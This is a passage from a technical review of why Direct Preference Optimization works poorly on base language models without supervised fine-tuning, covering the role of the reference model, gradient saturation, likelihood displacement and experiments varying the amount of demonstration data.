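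*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a related problem. When the DPO loss included header and termination tokens, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or broke off abruptly, so Meta left those tokens out of the loss for both answers. Meta's researchers hypothesize that this happened because DPO has to raise and lower the likelihood of the shared tokens at the same time. That explanation fits the termination tokens well, but it fits less well for a header that directly follows the prompt, because the two contributions to the loss cancel there.

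Masking the formatting markers would not help a base model, because DPO would then give it no signal about how to use them. Llama 3 had already learned to use its markers in SFT, so Meta only had to keep DPO from disrupting that behavior. Meta also added the SFT loss on the chosen answers, multiplied by 0.2, partly to preserve formatting and partly to stop the probability of those answers from falling.

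### What the reference model allows

DPO may also do poorly on a base model because of the reference model. The optimal solution to the RLHF objective shows how far the penalty lets a model move away from a poor reference.

For one prompt, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the answers that the model $\pi$ writes. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

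where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, but any other answer can end up with most of the probability if its reward is high enough relative to $\beta$.

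Suppose a base model gives a well-formed answer 1% of the time, and graders prefer a well-formed answer to a badly formed one 95% of the time. Under the usual preference model, $\sigma(\text{reward gap}) = 0.95$, so the gap is $\ln(0.95/0.05) = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$. The odds of a well-formed answer start at 1 to 99. If all answers of the same kind have the same reward, the optimum multiplies these odds by $\exp(2.94/\beta)$, which is $19^{1/\beta}$.

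| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Share of well-formed answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 361 | 78% |
| 0.1 | about 6 trillion | practically 100% |

Raising the share of well-formed answers from 1% to 100% requires a KL divergence from the base model of at least $\ln 100$, or 4.6. At $\beta = 1$ the resulting penalty is larger than the 2.9 gain in average reward, so the best model makes only part of this change. At $\beta = 0.1$ the minimum penalty is 0.46, well below the gain. With this $\beta$, even a base model that wrote one well-formed answer in a billion would end up writing almost only well-formed answers.

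So the reference penalty alone can't explain why DPO fails on a base model at $\beta = 0.1$, the setting in Saeidi and colleagues' runs. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the reference claim, though the claim is still somewhat plausible where preferences are weak. If graders preferred well-formed answers only 60% of the time, the factor at $\beta = 0.1$ would be about 58, as in the KTO paper's argument, and the share at the optimum would be 37%.

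The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the reward reflects what graders think of every possible answer, including rambling ones, but neither assumption holds in real preference training.

### Pairs from other models

The 95% in the example comes from comparing well-formed answers with badly formed ones. Public preference data contains few such comparisons, because chat models wrote most of the preferred and rejected answers. Graders may strongly dislike text that never ends, but the data won't show this if they never see any.

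Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive an optimum that depends only on the data. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and assume that the two answers in a pair are independent draws. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

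If 98% of both the chosen and the rejected answers are well formed, the ratio is 1 for well-formed and badly formed answers alike, so the same base model's share of well-formed answers stays at 1% for any value of $\beta$. If only 96% of the rejected answers are well formed, the optimal share at $\beta = 0.1$ rises to 93%. A small contrast is therefore enough in principle, though a short training run might not pick it up because so few pairs show it. If every chosen and rejected answer is well formed, the ratio for badly formed answers is zero divided by zero, and the data provides no information about them.

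Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO step leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer could never appear in the pairs. This doesn't hold for a real network, where answers share weights and probabilities must sum to 1, so the probabilities of unseen answers do change, but the loss contains no term to steer them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO has exactly one optimum when every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the pairs and some probability under the reference, although in general no simple formula gives it. Real pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, which leaves room for solutions like the one that puts 0.8 probability on a third answer.

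The source of the rejected answers could change this picture. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), which concerns software agents that learn from expert actions, considers rejected actions sampled from the reference model. At the first step, the average DPO gradient with respect to the model's raw scores (logits) then points in the same direction as the SFT gradient. The chosen term moves the model toward the experts' distribution and the rejected term moves it away from its own. SFT does the same, but DPO weights the change by $\beta/2$. The *Agentic-DPO* reference had already been through SFT, but this step of the argument works for any reference. If the rejected answers were sampled from a base model, DPO would begin as SFT on the chosen answers at one twentieth of the strength, for $\beta = 0.1$. Pan and colleagues similarly find that training essentially reduces to SFT when the chosen answers stay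 fixed and fresh rejected ones are sampled from the current model.

In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of mismatched data using 100 possible answers arranged on a line. The model's own answers clustered around one point and the preferred answers around another. When preference pairs came evenly from the whole line, DPO's strongest updates could land far from both clusters. When the pairs came from the model's own distribution, DPO behaved much like a reinforcement learning loss. The simulation is far simpler than a language model, but its result agrees with the algebra.

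Outside data is also why Rafailov and colleagues fit the reference model to the chosen answers when no SFT model is available. Ideally, the reference model writes both answers in each pair, so the comparisons concern text it is likely to produce. When the pairs come from another model that is unavailable, fitting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the chosen answers brings it closer to that model, which reduces the mismatch they call distribution shift.

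They needed this for a set of 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, whose answers came from an unknown language model. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a base model, on the chosen answers and then ran DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tried that improved on the chosen answers in the test data. The experiment shows that the recipe works, but they report no DPO run on the raw base model, so it remains unclear whether the fine-tuning was necessary. Fine-tuning also raises the probability of everything the chosen and rejected answers share, including the closing marker, an effect their explanation doesn't mention.

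### Saturation and small learning rates

At $\Delta = 30$, the weight of a pair is about a tenth of its starting value. The average response in Meta's general English preference data has 271 tokens. For answers of that length, raising the probability of each token in the chosen answer by about 6% and lowering the probability of each token in the rejected answer by a similar proportion is enough to produce a margin of 30. This reduces the DPO loss on the pair from 0.69 to 0.05. A model can therefore come close to the minimum loss through many small changes in word choice, whereas raising the probability of the closing marker from 0.001 to 0.9 requires a large change in a single token.

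*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes this with a simple model, in which training on a pair effectively stops once its weight drops below some threshold $\tau$. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ gives the margin at that point:

$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

For a threshold of 0.005, chosen here only for illustration, the formula gives these values.

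| $\beta$ | Weight at the start | Margin at which training stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 44 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |

Lowering $\beta$ lets the model move further, but if $\beta$ is too small, the starting weight is also so small that training hardly begins. The paper calls this a dead zone and proposes removing the factor $\beta$ from the gradient, so that the weight starts at one half for every $\beta$. Raghavendra and colleagues trained base models with different values of $\beta$, which tests the same trade-off in practice.

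A fixed threshold is a simplification, because optimizers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which removes most of the effect of a constant factor. A starting weight of 0.05 therefore doesn't make DPO's updates twenty times smaller than SFT's. But differences between pairs remain. *ξ-DPO* (2026) notes that, for a closely related loss, a higher $\beta$ makes the gradient fade faster on pairs the model already separates and strengthens it on pairs in the wrong order.

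Measurements confirm that DPO saturates, but more in some runs than in others. *LSC-DPO* (2026) tracks the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ and finds that it is high early in training, then settles at a lower level. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracks the gradient coefficient over the first 4,500 training examples for four model architectures on two preference datasets. Some of the eight combinations saturated substantially and others very little, so saturation is not a general explanation for failure.

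Small learning rates also limit how far training moves the model. Rafailov and colleagues used $1\times10^{-6}$ by default, and recent work uses similar rates. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) trains Llama 3 8B at $5\times10^{-7}$ after SFT, and *ξ-DPO* uses rates from $6\times10^{-7}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$. Llama 3's developers used $1\times10^{-5}$ for DPO, the same rate as for SFT on their largest models. DPO can therefore work at a much higher rate, at least after SFT and with masking and a likelihood term to stabilize it.

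A low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, since KTO and CPO worked at the same rate in Saeidi and colleagues' comparison. Saturation doesn't fully explain it either, since KTO's gradient also shrinks as an answer's log-ratio moves away from the reference point.

A base model could learn from the thousands of well-formed chosen answers in these pairs if the loss rewarded their probability. The most likely cause is that the preference loss depends only on the difference between the two answers in each pair, and both are well formed, so what the base model most needs to learn cancels out. The comparison used only one base model, so this is a strong suspicion and not yet a settled result.

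### Does DPO favour some starting points?

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, offer a different theory of why DPO depends on SFT. They define $x_1 = \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ and $x_2 = \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, write the loss as $-\log\big(x_1^\beta/(x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta)\big)$, and differentiate. In terms of the weight of the pair, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, their derivatives are

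$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{x_2}$$

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2/x_1$ times the size of the derivative with respect to $x_2$. As training raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, this ratio drops below 1, and Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO suppresses bad answers faster than it promotes good ones. They also plot the gradients for different probabilities of the two answers. A model that starts with low probabilities for both gets little help in raising the good answer, and one that starts with high probabilities for both has small gradients and learns slowly. On this view, poor SFT leaves a model with starting probabilities from which DPO learns poorly, though the paper contains no experiments.

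The asymmetry comes from the choice of variables. Suppose $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is then one quarter the size of the derivative with respect to $x_2$. But a change of 0.1 is 5% of $x_1$ and 20% of $x_2$, which accounts for all of the factor of four. Multiplying each derivative by its variable gives the derivative with respect to the variable's logarithm, and these are equal and opposite. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the same symmetry for logits, which are closer to what training adjusts. Ma and colleagues repeat the probability-ratio argument and call the result a gradient imbalance, but in their first theorem DPO changes the logits of the two answers by equal amounts in opposite directions.

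The account of starting points also doesn't fit ordinary DPO, which starts from the reference model, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ both begin at 1 for every model. Starting points differ in the plot only because Feng and colleagues set both reference probabilities to 1, which they say simulates training without a reference model. Even with that setting, whole answers are so improbable that nearly every model would start in the same corner. If each token has a probability of one half, a 271-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-82}$, and SFT doesn't change that enough to move the model across the plot.

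In *ASFT*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) extend the plot to other losses built on the same preference model. They also propose a loss that they say is insensitive to the starting model. Its term for the chosen answer is $-\log\sigma\big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\big)$, which simplifies to $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, the SFT loss. If their loss does work from a poor starting point, the obvious reason is that it directly trains the likelihood of the chosen answer.

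*Margin Dynamics* compares DPO with SFT when only two answers are possible. As the rejected answer becomes rare, SFT lowers its probability at a rate proportional to the square of that probability, while DPO lowers it at a rate proportional to the probability itself, as long as the weight hasn't faded. DPO therefore keeps lowering the probability after SFT has almost stopped. Like Feng and Yang's two-label task, though, the two-answer case leaves out other text that could gain the probability the rejected answer loses.

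*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) treats a model's logits as estimates of how good an unfinished answer is likely to turn out. It argues that these estimates are partly random before SFT and that SFT quickly brings them to reasonable values. Its evidence is that the estimate for the start of an answer converges rapidly during SFT. This is consistent with the need for some likelihood training, but it doesn't show that this training has to come before preference optimization.

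The equations from Yuan and colleagues are a better guide to how the starting model matters, because they concern the actual weights. The chosen answer gains probability only if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$. SFT on the chosen answers tends to shrink $g_w$, because the gradient is small for tokens the model already predicts well. By this condition, SFT could make DPO more likely to lower the chosen answer's probability. But a model that has had SFT starts with a high probability of answering properly, so it can lose some of that probability and still answer, whereas a small loss can stop a base model from answering at all.

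## Measurements of how far preference training moves a model

If an SFT model can tolerate some drop in the probability of a good answer and a base model can't, it matters how large a drop preference training causes. Benchmark scores don't measure this. Several groups have measured it by comparing the probabilities of answers and individual tokens before, during and after training.

### The probability of the chosen answer

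In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers both fall during training. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest test uses one prompt, which asks whether the model would make a certain statement, and single-token answers. They trained three models on such a prompt for 100 steps of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. They ran the test both after a pass of SFT on 1,000 similar prompts and from the raw base model. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

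| Model | Chosen / rejected | DPO after SFT | DPO on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

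The drop was smaller without SFT in four of the six cases, so displacement is not a special weakness of base models. (The SFT was very light, about 30 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, and a full SFT stage might have made more difference.)

These figures also overstate the damage, because they measure the fall from the highest point in training rather than from the start. In base Llama 3 8B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.64 after five steps, so DPO had itself produced the peak of 0.94. By step 100, most of the probability had shifted to lowercase "yes", with or without a leading space. When "Sure" was the chosen token, it lost nearly all its probability to forms of "certain" around step 25 but recovered to end close to 1. In all six base-model cases, the chosen token was still among the three tokens whose probability had risen most by step 100 in most or all of the runs.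 The paper defines displacement by comparing the end of training with the beginning, so these results don't count as displacement.

The best-known example from the paper is that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. In OLMo 1B after SFT, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 in the first five steps. By step 25, however, two variants of "no" had gained a combined 0.99, leaving almost no probability for "Yes".

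So DPO can quickly teach a base model a new answer when the answer is one token long. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score, CHES, that predicts displacement. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors (hidden embeddings) over the positions of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This is Yuan and colleagues' condition for when the chosen answer's probability falls, but with hidden embeddings instead of gradients. It takes less compute because it needs only one pass of the data through the model.

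Razin and colleagues scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 with similar scores. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in low-scoring groups. The edit distance between the two answers, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict these changes. The paper describes no SFT before these runs, so they appear to start from base models. If so, whether DPO lowers the log-probability a base model gives to chosen answers depends heavily on the training pairs.

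DPO can make even an instruction-tuned model worse at the behavior it is being trained for. Razin and colleagues used it to train Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, on pairs of answers that each model had written itself. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. When they instead used pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, taken from a range of other models, the preferred answers became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop.

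The mathematics suggests that DPO doesn't teach what both answers have in common. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, where the shared trait was refusal, DPO also made the models refuse less often than before. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented this drop, and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates more. DPO might also weaken any tendency a base model has to answer in good form, though the experiments tested only refusals.

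### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their finished chat versions one token at a time. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the chat model's answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

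For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked the token the chat model chose first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. At the remaining positions, the tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot". Names and facts usually appeared at positions where the two models agreed. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions shrank as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment training mostly teaches an assistant's style, and that the knowledge is already in the base model.

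This comparison makes a base model look more capable than it is in use, because at every position the base model continues an answer that the chat model has begun well. A small share of differing tokens can also matter a lot. At 7.8%, a 271-token answer contains about 21 places where the base model would probably have written something else. These cluster at the start, where the text becomes either an answer or another exam question.

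Lin and colleagues prompted base models with three fixed example answers and a system prompt, without any training. In their evaluation, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. This also fits the view that a base model mainly needs to be steered toward producing the right kind of text.

The study can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. Llama 2 Chat had both, while the other two chat models, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, had only SFT. The share of shifted tokens was similar in all three, which suggests that SFT alone can produce a change of this size.

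Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, isolated the preference stage by running DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from the Zephyr team's SFT version of Mistral 7B. They compared each token's log-probability before and after on held-out answers. Most tokens lost a little probability and a few changed drastically. A log-probability difference of −10 means a token has become about 22,000 times less likely. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-sequence token lost the most, and it lost more at lower $\beta$.

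DPO, like alignment training as a whole, strongly changes the probabilities of a small set of tokens. But it makes the end-of-sequence token less likely, which is a problem for a base model because it already has trouble stopping. After SFT, a model gives this token enough probability that it can lose some and still stop. In the best DPO run, answers became about 75% longer, but the score still doubled.

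Distances between weights are a less informative measure of such changes, because a small shift in the weights can have a large effect on one token. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* cites 2025 work suggesting that RLHF usually moves the weights only a little.

### How tightly the reference holds the model

Liu and colleagues also varied $\beta$ for two SFT models, the Zephyr team's and Tulu 2 7B, a version of Llama 2. Each SFT model was both the starting point and the reference for its own runs. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and the share of held-out pairs in which the model assigns the higher probability to the chosen answer.

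| $\beta$ | Mistral score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly | Tulu score | Tulu pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the trained Mistral model still gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one in about half the pairs. Compared with the reference model, it had raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's in 71.8% of pairs, which is what the DPO loss rewards. A lower $\beta$ let both models move far enough from the reference to reverse more of the incorrect rankings, but past a certain point their writing got worse even as their rankings kept improving.

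Liu and colleagues tested what the reference contributes by removing it from the loss while keeping the same Mistral starting model. At its best setting, this version scored 12.84, against 16.25 with the reference, and its answers were more than three times as long as the SFT model's. Its end-of-sequence probabilities also distinguished chosen from rejected answers less clearly. An SFT reference therefore helped a model that had already been through SFT, probably in part by limiting how far it could drift from ending its answers on time.

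Other methods get this stability without a reference model. SimPO, for example, divides each answer's log-probability by its length and trains toward a fixed margin between the two answers. *Mitigating Mismatch* reports AlpacaEval 2 scores of 30.7 for SimPO and 24.3 for DPO, both starting from Llama 3 8B after SFT.

### Better references for the same starting model

Using a reference other than the starting model changes the weight of each pair from the first step of training. With $\beta = 0.05$, a pair starts with 46% more weight than usual if the reference's log-probability gap is 20 larger than the starting model's, and 46% less if it is 20 smaller.

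Liu and colleagues kept their two SFT starting models and tried Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct as stronger reference models. On their own, these reference models score 20.55 and 34.40, respectively.

| Starting model | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

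Each score is the best over several values of $\beta$. The most capable reference did not improve the Mistral model's score, and with the Mistral reference, Tulu scored below the 8.50 it had before DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference helps only if it is similar to the model being trained, for instance if the two belong to the same family or have similar pretraining data. Two starting models are too few to establish this, and Tulu gained less than one point.

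In the combinations where a stronger reference helped, the best $\beta$ was 1.0, far above the 0.01 or 0.02 that worked best when the SFT model was its own reference. This makes sense because a stronger reference may already separate the answers the way training is meant to, whereas any change to a model that is its own reference counts as drift.

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) get a similar reference without an outside model. They train an SFT model with DPO or SimPO, then train the original SFT model again with DPO, using the model from the first run as the reference. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

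| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO-trained reference | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The models in the first and third settings had three epochs of SFT on UltraChat before any preference training, although the paper calls these settings "Base". The extra computation doesn't explain the gains, because two epochs of ordinary DPO brought the first two models to 11.0 and 35.2, both below Pre-DPO.

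A better reference model doesn't fully explain the gains either. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into halves A and B and trained a reference on each, this time using Qwen2.5 3B after SFT. The A reference scored 11.6 and the B reference 13.9. Yet when they trained on A, the weaker reference gave the better result, 13.9 against 12.9. On B, the choice of reference made almost no difference (14.1 and 13.8, with ordinary DPO at 13.9). This suggests that a useful reference helps identify which pairs the starting model can learn from, and works best on pairs it has already trained on. Liu and colleagues tried much the same procedure on Mistral in 2024, with smaller gains. Their DPO-trained reference scored 16.24, and training with it beat that score at only one of five values of $\beta$, reaching 16.75.

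*Mitigating Mismatch*, from February 2026, examines pairs on which the reference model prefers the rejected answer. A pair's weight depends on the model's progress relative to the reference, so it can shrink while the model still prefers the rejected answer, which the paper calls premature satisfaction. Suppose the reference favours the rejected answer by 40 in log-probability and training has reduced this gap to 5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the pair has only about 6% of its starting weight left.

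Its measurements on UltraFeedback include a raw base model, Llama 3 8B, which ranked the rejected answer above the chosen one more often than the SFT version did. A SimPO-trained version did so least often, but still in about 45% of pairs. By this measure, an SFT reference is better than a base reference, but most of the ranking errors remain.

The paper's remedy, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on such pairs by replacing its log-probability gap with zero. When training started from Llama 3 8B after SFT, this change alone raised the share of evaluation pairs ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. In the main results, HyPO scored 34.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 24.3, but the HyPO run also used a SimPO-trained reference and an extra margin. With the SFT model as reference, HyPO scored 29.3, so about half of the gain came from changing the reference. The paper's "Base" models had also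 been through SFT.

### Starting model or reference model

These studies show that once a model has had SFT, the reference model affects the result, often by several points. They don't show that SFT is useful because it supplies a reference, since none of them used a raw base model as the reference. They also can't show how much SFT helps as a starting point, because every starting model in the reference experiments already followed instructions.

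Separating the two roles requires four kinds of run.

| Starting model | Reference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | The usual recipe, which works |
| Base | Base | Poor chat models with DPO in the Zephyr and Saeidi comparisons |
| SFT | Base | One InstructGPT variant with reinforcement learning, reported only for its effect on standard benchmarks |
| Base | SFT | None of these studies |

The missing experiment would run all four combinations with one base model, one SFT model made from it and one set of preference pairs. Each combination would need its own search over $\beta$ and the learning rate, since the best $\beta$ changed by a factor of 50 or more when Liu and colleagues changed the reference. The experiment should record chat scores, how often each model ends its turn and how the log-probability of the chosen answers changes. If an SFT reference fixed the base model's problems,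 that would be good evidence for the claim about the reference. If the SFT model did just as well with a base reference, the benefit of SFT would have to come from the starting point.

For DPO, the gradient gives some reason to expect the second outcome, because the reference changes how much each pair counts but not the direction in which the pair pushes the model. Pan and colleagues therefore call the reference a "data weight adjuster". An SFT reference could give more weight to the few pairs that teach a base model to end its turn, but it could not teach this from pairs in which both answers end properly. In reinforcement learning, the penalty applies to text the model generates. If a base model ran on past the end of its answer, an SFT reference would assign the extra text a low probability, and the penalty would discourage it. The experiment would therefore also need a reinforcement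 learning version, which could well give a different answer.

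## Experiments that vary the amount of supervised data

None of the studies above ran DPO on a base model with an SFT reference. Varying the number of demonstrations is easier, and several groups have done it. If SFT mostly teaches a model to answer in the right form and then end its response, a small number of demonstrations should be enough, and adding more should soon stop helping.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

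In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training afterwards. They took 750 from question-and-answer, how-to and story-writing sites, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They kept the style of the answers uniform and varied the prompts as much as they could.

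Crowd workers then compared answers to 300 new prompts. In 65% of cases, they judged LIMA's answer at least as good as the one from text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF. They judged it at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations.

The model had to learn from the training set how to end its turn, because Zhou and colleagues added an end-of-turn token that was new to Llama. The original training set contained no dialogues, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model, it failed in 1 of 46. The test was very small, but the drop in failures was large.

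LIMA trained Llama 7B on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, but the quality score ChatGPT gave the model's responses stayed flat. Filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA shows that 1,000 SFT examples can be enough to produce a usable chat model, although the paper's 7B model trained more stably with at least 2,000. The experiments had no preference stage, so they don't show how much SFT preference optimization needs.

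### Splitting a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues divided a fixed budget of training examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. They did more than 1,000 training runs with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, of which demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none. Most runs used Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B with DPO, and the researchers repeated the experiment on smaller models from both families.

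The experiments covered four skills, each trained and tested separately: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, and grade-school maths. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers against reference answers, while IFEval measured instruction following and GSM8K measured maths. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization used different prompts, because reusing prompts had lowered performance in early runs.

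With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT gave the best results. As the number of examples grew, the best split moved towards preference data, often to three preference pairs for every demonstration. On summarization, helpfulness and maths, training on 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT worked about as well as training on 20,000 with 75% used for SFT.

The first of those mixtures contains 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs, and the second contains 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. Nearly all of the additional data was therefore demonstrations, and it produced almost no improvement. On maths, however, even the best split was only modestly better than using the whole budget for SFT.

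Feng and Yang also found that small amounts of preference data helped little when they trained GPT-2 to continue sonnets. They scored the output by its character overlap with the original text, and the score before DPO was about 42. DPO added 0.19 with 97 pairs built from the sonnets already used for SFT, 0.28 with 65 pairs from new prompts, and nothing with 325 pairs built from 65 prompts. This result is weak evidence on its own because GPT-2 is so small, and Feng and Yang attribute the small gains to both the model's size and the amount of data.

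The best share of demonstrations falls as the budget grows, but it doesn't fall to zero. In Raghavendra and colleagues' runs on the Llama models, SFT from the base model gave steadily better results with more data at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. DPO from the base model, which used the whole budget for preference pairs, did little or nothing for the smaller models on any task. At 8 billion, it eventually improved summarization and instruction following with enough pairs, but it improved maths only modestly.

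### Removing the last thousand demonstrations

Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the budget at 10,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and used 1,000, 100 or no demonstrations to see where the drop begins. They ran DPO and KTO on maths and instruction following. With fewer demonstrations, performance declined gradually on instruction following and much more sharply on maths. They report that using less than 10% of the budget for SFT improves results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15–20% compared with using none.

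They also checked 50 GSM8K answers from each model by hand for whether the final number was correct, whether the answer contained any step-by-step reasoning, and whether it followed the exact layout specified in the system message. That layout has numbered steps, each starting with "Step", and a final line with only the result.

The base model often replied with a bare number or phrase, despite the instruction. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, the model wrote out some reasoning, but it didn't learn the layout and got few more answers right. With 1,000 demonstrations followed by 9,000 pairs, the model learned the layout and scored much better.

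In one example, the model has to find the price of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels, which together cost $99. The base model answered $200. After 1,000 demonstrations, the model laid out the steps properly but subtracted the $5, giving $94. DPO alone produced numbered lines without the word "Step", and the last several repeated the same meaningless sum. SFT followed by DPO gave the correct answer, $104.

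The average lengths of the 50 answers show the same rambling that DPO without SFT produced in the KTO paper's experiments.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | 446 |
| 10,000 pairs | 568 |
| Training data, for comparison | 457 |

A timid learning rate is a less likely culprit here than in the Zephyr ablation. SFT on 1,000 demonstrations took 125 updates at a peak rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, while DPO on 10,000 pairs took 1,250 updates at $5\times10^{-6}$. Multiplying rate by updates gives 0.00625 in both cases. By this crude measure, the DPO-only run could move the weights as far as the SFT run that taught the layout. (Both trained small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, and left the original weights alone.)

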